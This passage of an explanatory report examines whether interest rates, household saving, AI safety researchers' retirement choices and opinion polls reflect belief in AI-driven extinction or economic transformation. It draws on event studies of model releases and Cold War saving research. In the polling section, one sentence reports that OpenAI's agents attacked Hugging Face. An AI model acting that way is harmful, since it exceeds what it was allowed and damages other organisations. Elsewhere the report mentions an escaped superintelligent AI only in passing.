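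There are also theoretical exceptions, most of which affect only growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If AI keeps inventing products that people badly want, an extra dollar could remain valuable however rich they become. The same could be true if people care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours, since everyone would get richer together. Chow and colleagues accept that real rates might not respond to a boom in either case, but rates would still respond to a risk of extinction.

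Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as a forum post in January 2023 and offered two interpretations of the low interest rates at the time. Either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were wrong and anyone who recognized this could profit by betting that rates would rise.

Rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the thirty-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He estimated that long-term rates had risen about 3.5 percentage points since the worst of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He thought that rates, which are still within their historical range, rule out a confident expectation of 30% growth any time soon but don't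 rule out 5% growth, which would itself be astounding for a rich country.

The formula gives a similar answer for extinction. If all 2.75 points of the rate were compensation for extinction risk, with no impatience and no growth, the implied risk would be about 56% over thirty years. If impatience and growth each account for 1 point, the remaining 0.75 points imply a risk of 20%. With a curvature of 2 and growth of 1.5%, impatience and growth alone should produce a rate of 4%, which is more than the actual 2.75% and leaves no compensation for extinction risk. The rate is therefore hard to reconcile with a general belief that extinction is nearly certain, but it is about as consistent with a belief in a 20% risk as with a belief in no risk.

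A higher interest rate would not prove that investors were afraid of AI. AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises rates whether or not investors expect humanity to survive. A 2026 Reuters column argued that AI investment, which Goldman Sachs estimated at $7.6 trillion over five years, was perhaps a bigger influence on bonds than that month's oil shock.

### Yields around the release of new models

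Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors think AI might transform the economy, a surprisingly good or bad model should change the price even of bonds unrelated to AI.

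Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models, and lasted for about six weeks afterward. Yields on inflation-linked and corporate bonds fell similarly.

Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using the forecasting site Metaculus, where people predict when the first general AI system will appear. The median forecast date moved earlier around the time of 17 of the releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around those 17, which forecasters apparently read as signs of faster progress.

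Thirty dates are not many, and a great deal else happened in those years. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4, for instance. The economists therefore checked in several ways whether chance could explain the pattern:

- They picked 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and counted how often yields moved as much around those dates.
- They kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, which allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another.
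- They ranked the releases by the change in the forecast and by the change in yields, and tested whether the two rankings matched.

The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of bonds examined. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if yields had no connection with the releases. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as reasonable evidence of a connection.

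| Test | Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates | All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Random dates | 17 with faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Random dates | 13 with slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Shifted bond data | All (to July 2025) | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Shifted bond data | Faster progress | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Shifted bond data | Slower progress | 1.000 | 1.000 |
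| Matching ranks | All 30 | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is good over the shorter period and weak over the longer one. The last row directly tests the contrast between good and bad news, and the link disappears when the period is doubled. The falls around the faster releases kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi removed any one, two or three dates, and when they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. At long maturities, the falls were also larger than those around dates drawn from central bank meetings, inflation reports and technology conferences.

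### Why good news for AI might lower yields

The bond market moved in the opposite direction to what the formula predicts if faster AI progress makes either a boom or extinction more likely. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) reports that the economists were "very, very surprised".

Taken literally, the standard model implies that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly probability investors gave to an extreme outcome by 0.098 points, or did some of both. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the drop in probability adds up to 2.9 points. Unless other news kept raising that probability between releases, investors must have started with at least 2.9% a year, nearly three times what Hinton's estimate implies, and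 then abandoned that view as AI improved, which is hard to believe.

Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary long-term bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones. Both kinds would be worthless after an extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone should move their prices by the same proportion. The difference suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation in the distant future.

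Several other explanations do not require investors to have lowered their estimates of growth or extinction risk. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose choices set the price of safe bonds lose income or fear that they will. This second group saves more, so the safe rate falls even though the economy grows faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe rate drops to nearly zero. Long-term yields fall slightly in the model, which fits the observed falls better than the standard model does.

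Ricardo Caballero proposes that AI makes the rich richer and that they save much of what they gain, putting some of it into bonds. This explanation and Maresca's both depend on gains for owners of capital, so one might expect share prices to jump around the same dates. The S&P 500 and the shares of the chip maker Nvidia mostly did not, though share prices are volatile enough to hide a modest effect.

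Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that AI-led growth would improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. The cost of insuring against a US default should then fall after a release, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this. None of these theories explains why yields fall after good news but don't rise after bad news. This may be because even the "bad" releases were mildly good news. On average, they raised the probability that Metaculus users gave to human-level AI before 2040 by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the others.

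Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their results suggest that investors expect AI to affect the whole economy, not only technology companies. But yields would also move if investors expected a somewhat different distribution of income or a larger supply of savings, so the fall in yields is not evidence that anyone is preparing for extinction.

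### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, asked whether the pattern holds for a different set of models. Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's original sample were closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights secret. Björkegren examined 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

The yield on thirty-year US bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points over the 15 trading days either side of a closed AI model's release. It rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around the release of open models. When all 47 releases were pooled, the effect was close to zero.

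Most explanations do not easily account for this result, because open and closed models use much the same technology. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, to bring more growth or more danger, or to lead more firms to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push rates up. Release dates may also coincide with other market news for reasons nobody has identified. The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones, because in some tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the general trend.

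He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back, which was the central contrast in the other study. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, the contrast remained but became statistically weaker. The pattern depends too much on which models are counted to support conclusions about investors' fears.

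By Björkegren's account, the original estimates implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 had left long-term yields 1.5 points lower than they would otherwise have been, so something else would have had to push yields up by a similar amount without anyone noticing. His pooled result makes this less of a puzzle, because if the effects of open and closed releases roughly cancel, only a much smaller offsetting rise would be needed.

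### Whether believers could move the price

Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2040 can't collect on a bet that it will. She can bet on higher interest rates by borrowing thirty-year bonds, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. If the real rate rose from 2.75% to 5%, a thirty-year bond with a single payment at the end would lose almost half its value, and she would make a large profit. But this requires other investors to become alarmed while there is still time to spend the money, and if yields fall in the meantime, she may have to close the bet at a loss. Professional investors could therefore think extinction fairly likely and still have little reason to trade on it.

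This weakens the evidence from bond prices, but the formula does not depend on bets. A person who expects to die can save less and spend the money now, and she benefits whether or not anyone comes to agree with her. If enough people did this, real rates would rise even if no one speculated.

To spend more than their savings, people need a loan that falls due after the expected catastrophe, and few can borrow for decades without a house as collateral, or at a rate close to the government's. People with no savings and no access to credit can't influence bond prices, however frightened they are. In the simplest model with borrowing limits that Chow and colleagues consider, the real rate is lower than in the basic formula but still rises by as much when growth or the extinction hazard goes up. That result assumes that the savers who set bond prices share the belief in faster growth or a higher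 hazard.

People and institutions with a great deal of money have the most influence on long-term rates. They include pension funds and insurers that hold bonds to cover payments they have already promised. An engineer who puts P(doom) at 50% and cuts her pension contributions has almost no effect on these rates. Low real rates are therefore better evidence about large investors than about the public or AI researchers.

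People might also respond to transformative AI by saving more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will take over work now done by people, and that each household's share of the resulting income will depend on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth beforehand. In his model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, even though the extra saving might be expected to lower them. Households accept low returns on productive capital because owning it gives them a claim on future AI income. Interest rates probably rise because a household that lends its money gives up some of that claim and wants compensation.

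Actual rates are nowhere near 10%, so investors evidently aren't running such a race on a large scale. But in the model, people who expect transformative AI save more than people who don't, so high saving isn't evidence of disbelief. In a passage quoted by Blockworks, Maresca wrote that this paper and his later one "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If the arrival of AI could make rates either soar or collapse, economists can't infer much about investors' expectations from rates that have done neither.

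The demand for safety also makes bond prices harder to interpret. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI may lower real rates in the medium term because worried people save more as a precaution. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in the demand for bonds, but the mechanism is standard and applies to worries about catastrophe as well as job loss.

Suppose a disaster halves everyone's consumption but leaves most people alive and the government still able to pay its debts. At a curvature of 2, an extra dollar would then be worth four times as much to the survivors. A 1% yearly chance of this disaster lowers the safe real rate by about 3 points, because people want to own something that will still pay out afterwards. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by about 1 point. A fund manager who expects a survivable AI catastrophe may therefore buy the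 same bonds that one who expects extinction would sell. Investors who gave each event a 1% yearly chance would accept lower yields than investors who feared neither. Andrews and Farboodi attribute little of the fall in yields to uncertainty about growth, but their calculation assumes that this uncertainty follows a bell curve, which leaves out sudden collapses in consumption.

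## Saving and life plans when people expect disaster

Bond prices mostly reflect the decisions of large investors, so household saving is better evidence of what ordinary people expect. Someone who thinks she may not live to retire has less reason to save for retirement. Economists looked for this effect during the Cold War, when many Americans told pollsters they expected a nuclear war. In 2026 several AI safety researchers described what they do with their own money. How much less people should save when they expect disaster depends on how large the risk is and how much they mind being poor.

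### How much a risk of extinction should reduce saving

Suppose a woman has $100,000 to divide between two periods of equal length, her working life and her retirement. Her savings earn no interest, and she will have no other income when she retires. With probability *p* she will die before she can spend the savings. If her utility is logarithmic, she saves the amount *s* that maximises

*ln(100,000 − s) + (1 − p) × ln(s)*

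She goes on saving until the last dollar is worth as much to her later, allowing for the chance that she will be dead, as it is now. That happens when her spending in retirement is (1 − *p*) times her spending today, so the share she saves is

*(1 − p)/(2 − p)*

Without risk, she saves half the money. A 10% risk lowers the share to 47%, which moves only about $2,600 from her retirement to her working life. A 50% risk lowers it to a third. The 10% risk has a small effect because she will still need the money in nine cases out of ten. Each extra dollar she spends during her working life also helps her a little less than the one before, and each extra dollar taken from her retirement hurts a little more.

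Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1, and many economists think people are more averse to poverty than that implies. With a higher curvature, her spending in retirement should equal her spending today multiplied by (1 − *p*)^(1/curvature). The table shows the share she saves.

| Chance of dying before retirement | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
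| 10% | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| 70% | 23% | 35% | 44% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3% | 20% |

At a curvature of 5, even a 50% risk lowers her saving by only 7%. She fears having almost no money in old age so much that she saves for it even with only a 50% chance of living that long.

Other income in later life makes saving more sensitive to the risk. If she earns $100,000 now and expects $60,000 later, she saves $20,000 when there is no risk and about $15,800 when the risk is 10%, assuming logarithmic utility. At 50% she saves nothing, because her later income covers what she wants to spend in a retirement she may never reach. With a utility curvature of 5 instead, she would still save about $14,500. Two people who both put the risk at 50% could therefore reasonably save very different amounts, and a person who puts it at 10% should behave much like someone who ignores it.

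The probability in the formula is also usually lower than P(doom), because only a disaster before retirement makes the savings useless. The median AI safety leader gave a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If that risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of such a disaster in the next twenty years is about 7.5%. Someone retiring in twenty years should use that figure or a lower one, because it includes disempowerment, which she might survive.

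### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

*Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) tests whether the threat of nuclear war affected saving in the United States. It compares the share of income that American households and companies saved each year from 1948 to 1979 with the setting of the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the clock since 1947, and its board moves the hands towards midnight when it thinks nuclear war has become more likely. In Slemrod's data the clock stood at two minutes to midnight for much of the 1950s and at twelve minutes in the mid-1960s.

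After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, he found that each minute closer to midnight was associated with a fall of about 0.17 percentage points in the saving rate. The full move from twelve minutes to two was associated with a fall of 1.7 points, in a period when the rate averaged 10.2%.

Slemrod then used a two-period model, with interest and some later income, to check whether an effect of this size was plausible. He assumed that the chance of a fatal nuclear war within thirty years had varied by 5 to 20 percentage points. Saving would then vary by 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on how much the risk changed and on the curvature of utility. The middle case was about 2 points, close to what he found in the data.

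The evidence is thinner than it might seem from 32 years of data, because the clock's setting changed only eight times. Any other difference between a few long stretches could have produced the pattern. The clock also reflects the opinion of a magazine's board, and most households may never have looked at it. The estimate also depends heavily on how fear is measured. Slemrod tried a second index, which multiplied the danger of war by the number of Soviet weapons. With that index, moving the clock from nine minutes to four at 1979 levels of weaponry lowers the saving rate by 3.9 points, compared with about 0.8 points using the clock alone.

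He did not consider the tests conclusive. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) added an index of press coverage of nuclear war and again found that saving fell as the threat rose, but he again warned that the tests were not conclusive.

The Doomsday Clock moved from three minutes to midnight in 1984 to seventeen in 1991, which by Slemrod's first estimate should have raised the saving rate by more than 2 percentage points. But American households saved a smaller share of their income in the 1990s than in the early 1980s. Fear of nuclear war may still have affected saving, but other influences were evidently stronger.

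Comparing countries avoids the problem of having only one history to study. Gallup International asked people in many countries to rate the chance of a world war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, used answers from 20 OECD countries between 1981 and 1984 to compare saving with the share of people who put the chance at 50% or more. After adjusting for economic growth, the age of the population, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men who still worked, he found that net private saving rates were 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war that likely was 10 percentage points higher.

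That fall of 4.1 points is too large to be a simple effect of fear. The countries saved about 15% of income on average, so if a tenth of the population stopped saving, the national rate would fall by only about 1.5 points. For it to fall by 4.1, the fearful would have to run down their existing wealth, or many people who gave lower numbers would also have to save less out of fear. More likely, fearful countries differed from calm ones in other ways that affect saving. Sweden and the United States saved almost the same share of income, 9.5% and 9.6%, although 30% of Swedes and 55% of Americans gave a high number.

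The result also depends on giving large countries more weight. When Slemrod weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. Leaving out the United States made little difference.

Surveys of individuals are more convincing, because they compare fear and saving in the same people. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) uses telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also reported less favourable changes in their saving and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

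Even so, they could not assign fear to people at random. Someone who has just lost money may both save less and become gloomy about the world, and survey questions are unlikely to capture that completely. The surveys were also about a war that many people expected to survive, though not confidently. Survivors of a war might badly need their savings, so fear of war should reduce saving less than an equal fear of extinction.

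Early checks by other researchers gave mixed results. Slemrod reports that Patric Hendershott and Joseph Peek also found that fear reduced saving in the United States. Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent connection in national figures from several advanced countries, but did find one among individual American savers.

Fear of nuclear war probably lowered saving somewhat, based on the best data, which are on individuals. But the effect was modest compared with the fear people reported to pollsters. Slemrod calculated from polls that between a quarter and a half of Americans in the 1950s and 1960s plausibly thought a nuclear war likely within five years. In 1963, 89% put their own chances of surviving one at 50-50 or worse. Yet private saving stayed near a tenth of income throughout. If fear of AI had an effect of the same size today, it would be easy to miss in national saving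 figures, which move by a percentage point or two for many other reasons.

### Whether fear of extinction weakens the motive to prevent it

Preventing a catastrophe, like saving, usually means giving something up now for the sake of the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the risk of extinction may therefore make people less willing to reduce it.

In the model, each person faces a yearly chance *m* of dying while humanity survives and a yearly chance *M* of dying because humanity goes extinct. A selfish person gives next year's consumption (1 − *M*) × (1 − *m*) times the weight of this year's. If both risks are 1%, she discounts the future by about 2% a year and treats the two risks the same.

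If a person values her descendants' consumption as much as her own, and births exactly replace deaths, her own death does not reduce the number of people she cares about. Only the risk of extinction then affects her discounting, and she gives next year a weight of 1 − *M*. Raising her own chance of dying from 1% to 2% does not change her discount rate, but raising the extinction risk from 1% to 2% doubles it. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect news about extinction risk to make people at least as impatient as similar news about their own health, and more impatient if they care about their descendants.

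The reasoning about impatience is sound, but the effect may be small. According to a meta-analysis of experiments, adults discount the future by about 33% a year on average, so an extra percentage point for the risk of extinction is trivial by comparison. Economic models usually assume a rate of about 5%. Raising that to 6% lowers today's value of $100 due in thirty years from $23 to $17, which is noticeable but would not make most long-term projects pointless.

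The paradox also cannot easily explain present neglect, because a risk that people ignore cannot make them impatient. Growiec and Prettner themselves write that political decisions are made as if the risk of extinction were roughly zero. Their argument is better understood as a prediction of what would happen if people began to take the danger seriously.

That prediction depends on what the prevention does. A bridge built to last a century is worth less if humanity may die out sooner, but a measure that reduces the risk of extinction also makes people more likely to live to enjoy the benefits. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will work. This exception is very large, since people have little reason to pay for prevention they expect to fail.

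A simple calculation shows when the paradox still holds. A person with a 2% yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes would expect to live about 50 more years if there were no risk of extinction. The table shows roughly how many years of life she would expect to gain from three permanent reductions in extinction risk.

| Measure | Extinction risk of 1% a year | 3% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
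| Remove the whole risk | 17 years | 30 years | 42 years |
| Halve it | 7 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Cut it by 0.1 percentage points a year | 1.1 years | 0.4 years | 0.07 years |

A complete solution becomes more valuable as the danger grows, which is the opposite of what the paradox describes. The small fixed cut is worth about one-sixteenth as much in the last column as in the first, because someone saved from extinction this year will probably die in a later extinction soon afterwards. Halving the risk is worth most when the danger is moderate.

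How long prevention takes also matters. If a research programme needs twenty years to produce results, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving to use them when the risk is 1% a year, but only a 12% chance when it is 10%. Great danger therefore favours quick, thorough prevention over slow or minor measures. A person who came to believe in a 10% yearly risk might sensibly switch from funding doctoral students to campaigning for an international halt.

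The exception applies more to governments than to individuals. An ordinary person's contribution to prevention hardly affects her own chance of survival, so if she considers just her own interests, learning of the danger may only make her more impatient. She might then save less and give nothing. But people often have other motives for trying to prevent a disaster. In June 1982, six months after a poll found that 76% of Americans thought war likely within a few years, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

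### What six AI safety researchers do about retirement

In November 2026 Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and whether this had affected their finances. Mint summarises the answers, and the table shows them alongside the two-period example with no later income. The last column gives the share saved at curvatures of 1 and 5, assuming that the catastrophe would be fatal and that all of the stated risk falls before retirement.

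| Researcher | Stated risk from AI | What he does | Share saved in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Over 50% for extinction within a decade | Has stopped contributing | Under 33% / under 47% |
| David Krueger | Over 50% for extinction, potentially within five years | Does not plan for retirement | Under 33% / under 47% |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Plans much as he otherwise would | 23% / 44% |
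| Adam Gleave | 15% for catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more | 46% / 49% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can | 0.1% / 20% |
| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction possible, no figure given | Has changed nothing | Not applicable |

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligent AI. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but has paid nothing into it for about ten years. He now sees a chance of "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". In the example without later income, that belief would justify saving much less, but not nothing. Stopping altogether makes sense if he expects enough later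 income, including from the old account. With logarithmic utility and a 50% risk, half his present income would be enough.

His present estimate can't fully explain his choice to stop contributing, because he made that choice long before he gave the estimate. He left Google for the institute in 2014, so his contributions ended around then. If he does reach retirement, he will lack the past ten years of contributions and the returns on them.

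Krueger runs Evitable, another non-profit concerned with AI risk. He neglects retirement planning, which fits a belief that humanity may have only five years, but this is weak evidence because it costs him nothing now. He has also turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. That is stronger evidence that he holds the belief, because he gives up the money whether or not he is right.

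Gleave, who heads the research non-profit FAR.AI, fears a catastrophe and yet saves more, which is consistent with the example because he also fears that AI will take people's jobs, including his own. Suppose someone earns $100,000 now, expects $60,000 later and has logarithmic utility. A 15% risk of extinction lowers her saving from $20,000 to about $13,500. If she also expects AI to cut her later income to $20,000, her saving rises to about $35,000, because the expected loss of income affects her saving much more than the risk of extinction does.

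Gleave's investments fit the same view. He owns shares in AI infrastructure companies such as CoreWeave and in the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, and keeps about half his money in broad global index funds. He told Business Insider that if AI proves less important than he expects, he will lose money on the shares but have many years of earnings to make up for it. The shares work as insurance for his salary because they should do well if he can't find work.

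Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the highest estimate of the six and saves as much as he can. He explains that even a 99.9% risk leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and he would rather not be poor if he survives. A chance that small would justify saving almost nothing under logarithmic utility, but a fifth of the money under a utility curvature of 5.

His saving does not require such an extreme aversion to poverty, however, because his estimate covers a century. A 99.9% risk spread evenly over a hundred years leaves a 25% chance of surviving the next twenty. With that chance, the example gives a saving share of 20% with logarithmic utility and 43% at a curvature of 5. If he is twenty years from retirement, his saving is much less odd than his explanation makes it sound. According to the Business Insider report, he also refuses to invest directly in the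 laboratories that build advanced AI, so his fears affect what he invests in even though they have not stopped him from saving.

Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind, thinks an AI disaster on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years if governments and companies don't take enough precautions. Nearly everyone would survive such a disaster, and many would need their savings to get through it, so his cautious investments make sense given his main worry.

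Among the five who gave figures, the timing of the risk seems to matter more than its probability. Soares and Krueger, who do not save for retirement, expect the worst within five or ten years. Mowshowitz and Yampolskiy give higher probabilities over longer periods and still save. This fits the example, though five people could easily show this pattern by chance.

They are also an unusual group, since four of the six put the risk above 50%, while the median among AI safety leaders in February 2026 was 25%. A journalist writing about retirement has good reason to choose people who have striking views or have changed their lives because of AI. Business Insider cautioned that the six do not necessarily represent AI researchers. No one knows how much they would have saved if they were not worried about AI. These cases can show that some people with a high P(doom) save and others don't, but they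 can't show how common either response is or whether the belief caused it.

The title of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *no one in my org puts money in their pension*, suggests that Soares and Krueger are not alone. Elon Musk reaches the same conclusion about pensions as Soares, but from the opposite view of the future. He has told people not to worry about retirement saving because he expects AI to make everyone rich, according to Dagens PS. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, objected that more wealth from AI would not necessarily reach everybody.

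### Mowshowitz's advice to the worried

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote his practical advice well before the Business Insider report, and he still largely follows it. He tells people who fear AI to keep saving most of what they otherwise would, because a normal future may still happen and being unprepared for it would be stressful in the meantime. Money would also give them some influence over events if a crisis came.

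He adds that stopping contributions gains less than it seems to, because Americans who keep contributing can still withdraw the money early. They would pay income tax and usually a 10% penalty, but he thinks the tax advantages outweigh the penalty after relatively few years. A commenter on the forum post points out that US law also protects much of the money in retirement accounts from creditors in a bankruptcy, and that means-tested programs often don't count it.

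These points make the case for saving stronger than the two-period example suggests. The woman in the example loses all her savings if disaster strikes, but a real saver may see it coming and spend some of the money first. That requires a warning, though, and many of the people most afraid of AI expect little or none. Soares, for example, thinks an escaped superintelligent AI would probably act faster than the one in his book.

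Mowshowitz also advises against borrowing heavily, except through a mortgage. A loan due in 2033 lets a borrower spend more only if she doesn't intend to repay it, because otherwise she has to start setting the money aside now. As a precedent, he says the RAND Corporation's nuclear strategists "famously" did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough, but he gives no source. If the story is true, most of them presumably reached retirement and regretted not saving.

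His advice assumes uncertainty about how large the danger is and when it will come. Someone nearly sure that the world would end within two years would have much less reason to follow it, and he accepts that high enough confidence could justify taking on debt if the borrower also had a good use for the money. His conclusion is also the conventional one. Seven specialists in personal finance and AI told Business Insider in January 2026 that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy.

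### Children and careers

Some decisions about family and work are harder to undo than a pause in retirement saving. Krueger has chosen not to have children. Mowshowitz, whose risk estimate is at least as alarming, tells nearly everyone who wants children to have them. He thinks children make their parents' lives better even if the world then ends, and that a short life is better than none.

The two-period example explains why people with similar fears can disagree about whether to have children. Saving means spending less now for a benefit that comes only later, but parents enjoy much of the benefit of a child from the beginning. A risk of extinction therefore weakens the reasons for having a child less than it weakens the reasons for saving. It also raises the question of whether it is right to bring someone into the world who may die young. Mowshowitz answers that existing for a while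 is better than never existing. A person who rejects that could decide against children at a much lower level of risk.

Some people have given up much more. An earlier Business Insider article by Rob Price describes a researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten all of humanity within a few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety charities and has vowed not to date so that he can concentrate on his work. He is also building a shelter against engineered diseases for less than $10,000, with a pressurised tent, air filters and three years' supply of food.

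Henry's donations are much stronger evidence of belief than an empty retirement account, because he gives up a third of his income now and gets almost nothing back for himself. His shelter would be useless against an AI determined to kill everyone, so he must think a survivable disaster is likely enough to be worth the money. In the same article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says he has less money every year.

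Changing careers can also require sacrifice, but people rarely do it for a single reason. In the summer of 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research to work on AI safety. His fellow mathematician Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman made the move both because he was very worried that AI might kill everyone and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. AI may also have caused the second concern, but a mathematician who expects his subject to lose its appeal gives up less by leaving it.

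Timothy Gowers is less worried than Tsimerman, but he has joined the advisory panel of the institute Tsimerman founded. He joined because he does not know how worried he should be, and he wants many people to think about the question when the stakes are so high. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By this reasoning, people may change what they do about AI without being convinced that disaster is likely, as long as the work has some chance of helping.

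## What people say they worry about and would pay for

Few people have arranged their finances around AI as Soares and Gleave have, so opinion polls are the main evidence of what others think of the danger. Their results can look contradictory. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

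These answers are compatible, because people can think something might happen without worrying about it, and can worry about it without making it their top priority. Most people know they might get cancer but spend little time thinking about it. A voter who worries that AI will kill her may still care more about rent due this week.

### Likelihood, worry and rank

In the September poll for Politico, the research firm Public First asked Americans how large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% saw a real risk. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks that figure down. YouGov (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern instead. YouGov (2025) asked people to pick the most likely causes of human extinction, with AI among other dangers.

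| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | Likely 27% |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very concerned 18%, somewhat 27% |
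| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35% |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 US adult citizens | Likeliest causes of human extinction, up to three | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, AI 16% |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Their two top issues | AI 6% |

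Politico's 63% combines three answers. The most common was the mildest, a "moderate" risk, which someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably choose. The 17% who said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are harder to take literally. They would represent about 45 million adults, and if that many people expected to die before they retired, there should be some sign of it in household saving. But the reported answers don't include a timeframe, so some of these people may have meant the distant future.

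People may also agree with a statement about AI without checking it against their other opinions. Android Central (2025) reported on a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in which most thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of the sample must have accepted both. Both could be true, since a machine can be dangerous without being clever, but the usual argument for extinction risk assumes that AI will surpass human intelligence.

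Quinnipiac found that 73% of people were concerned, compared with 45% in YouGov's poll. Wording probably explains part of the gap, because Quinnipiac asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while YouGov asked about the stronger claim that it "will" end the human race. YouGov also let people answer "not sure", and 18% did. The rest of the gap may be a real change in opinion, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Coxon resigned from Anthropic between the two polls.

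Concern had hardly grown, at least before the 2026 incidents, even though AI had improved enormously. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults the same question in 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, almost the same share as in April 2026. YouGov did report a rise in concern after March 2025, so concern had probably dipped before then.

AI ranks low among dangers even when people are asked only about extinction. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 22% chose an asteroid as one of the likeliest causes of human extinction and 16% chose AI, although Ord considers AI 100,000 times as dangerous as an asteroid. People could pick only three causes, so AI's low share means they thought other causes were likelier, but it is little evidence of how likely they thought AI was.

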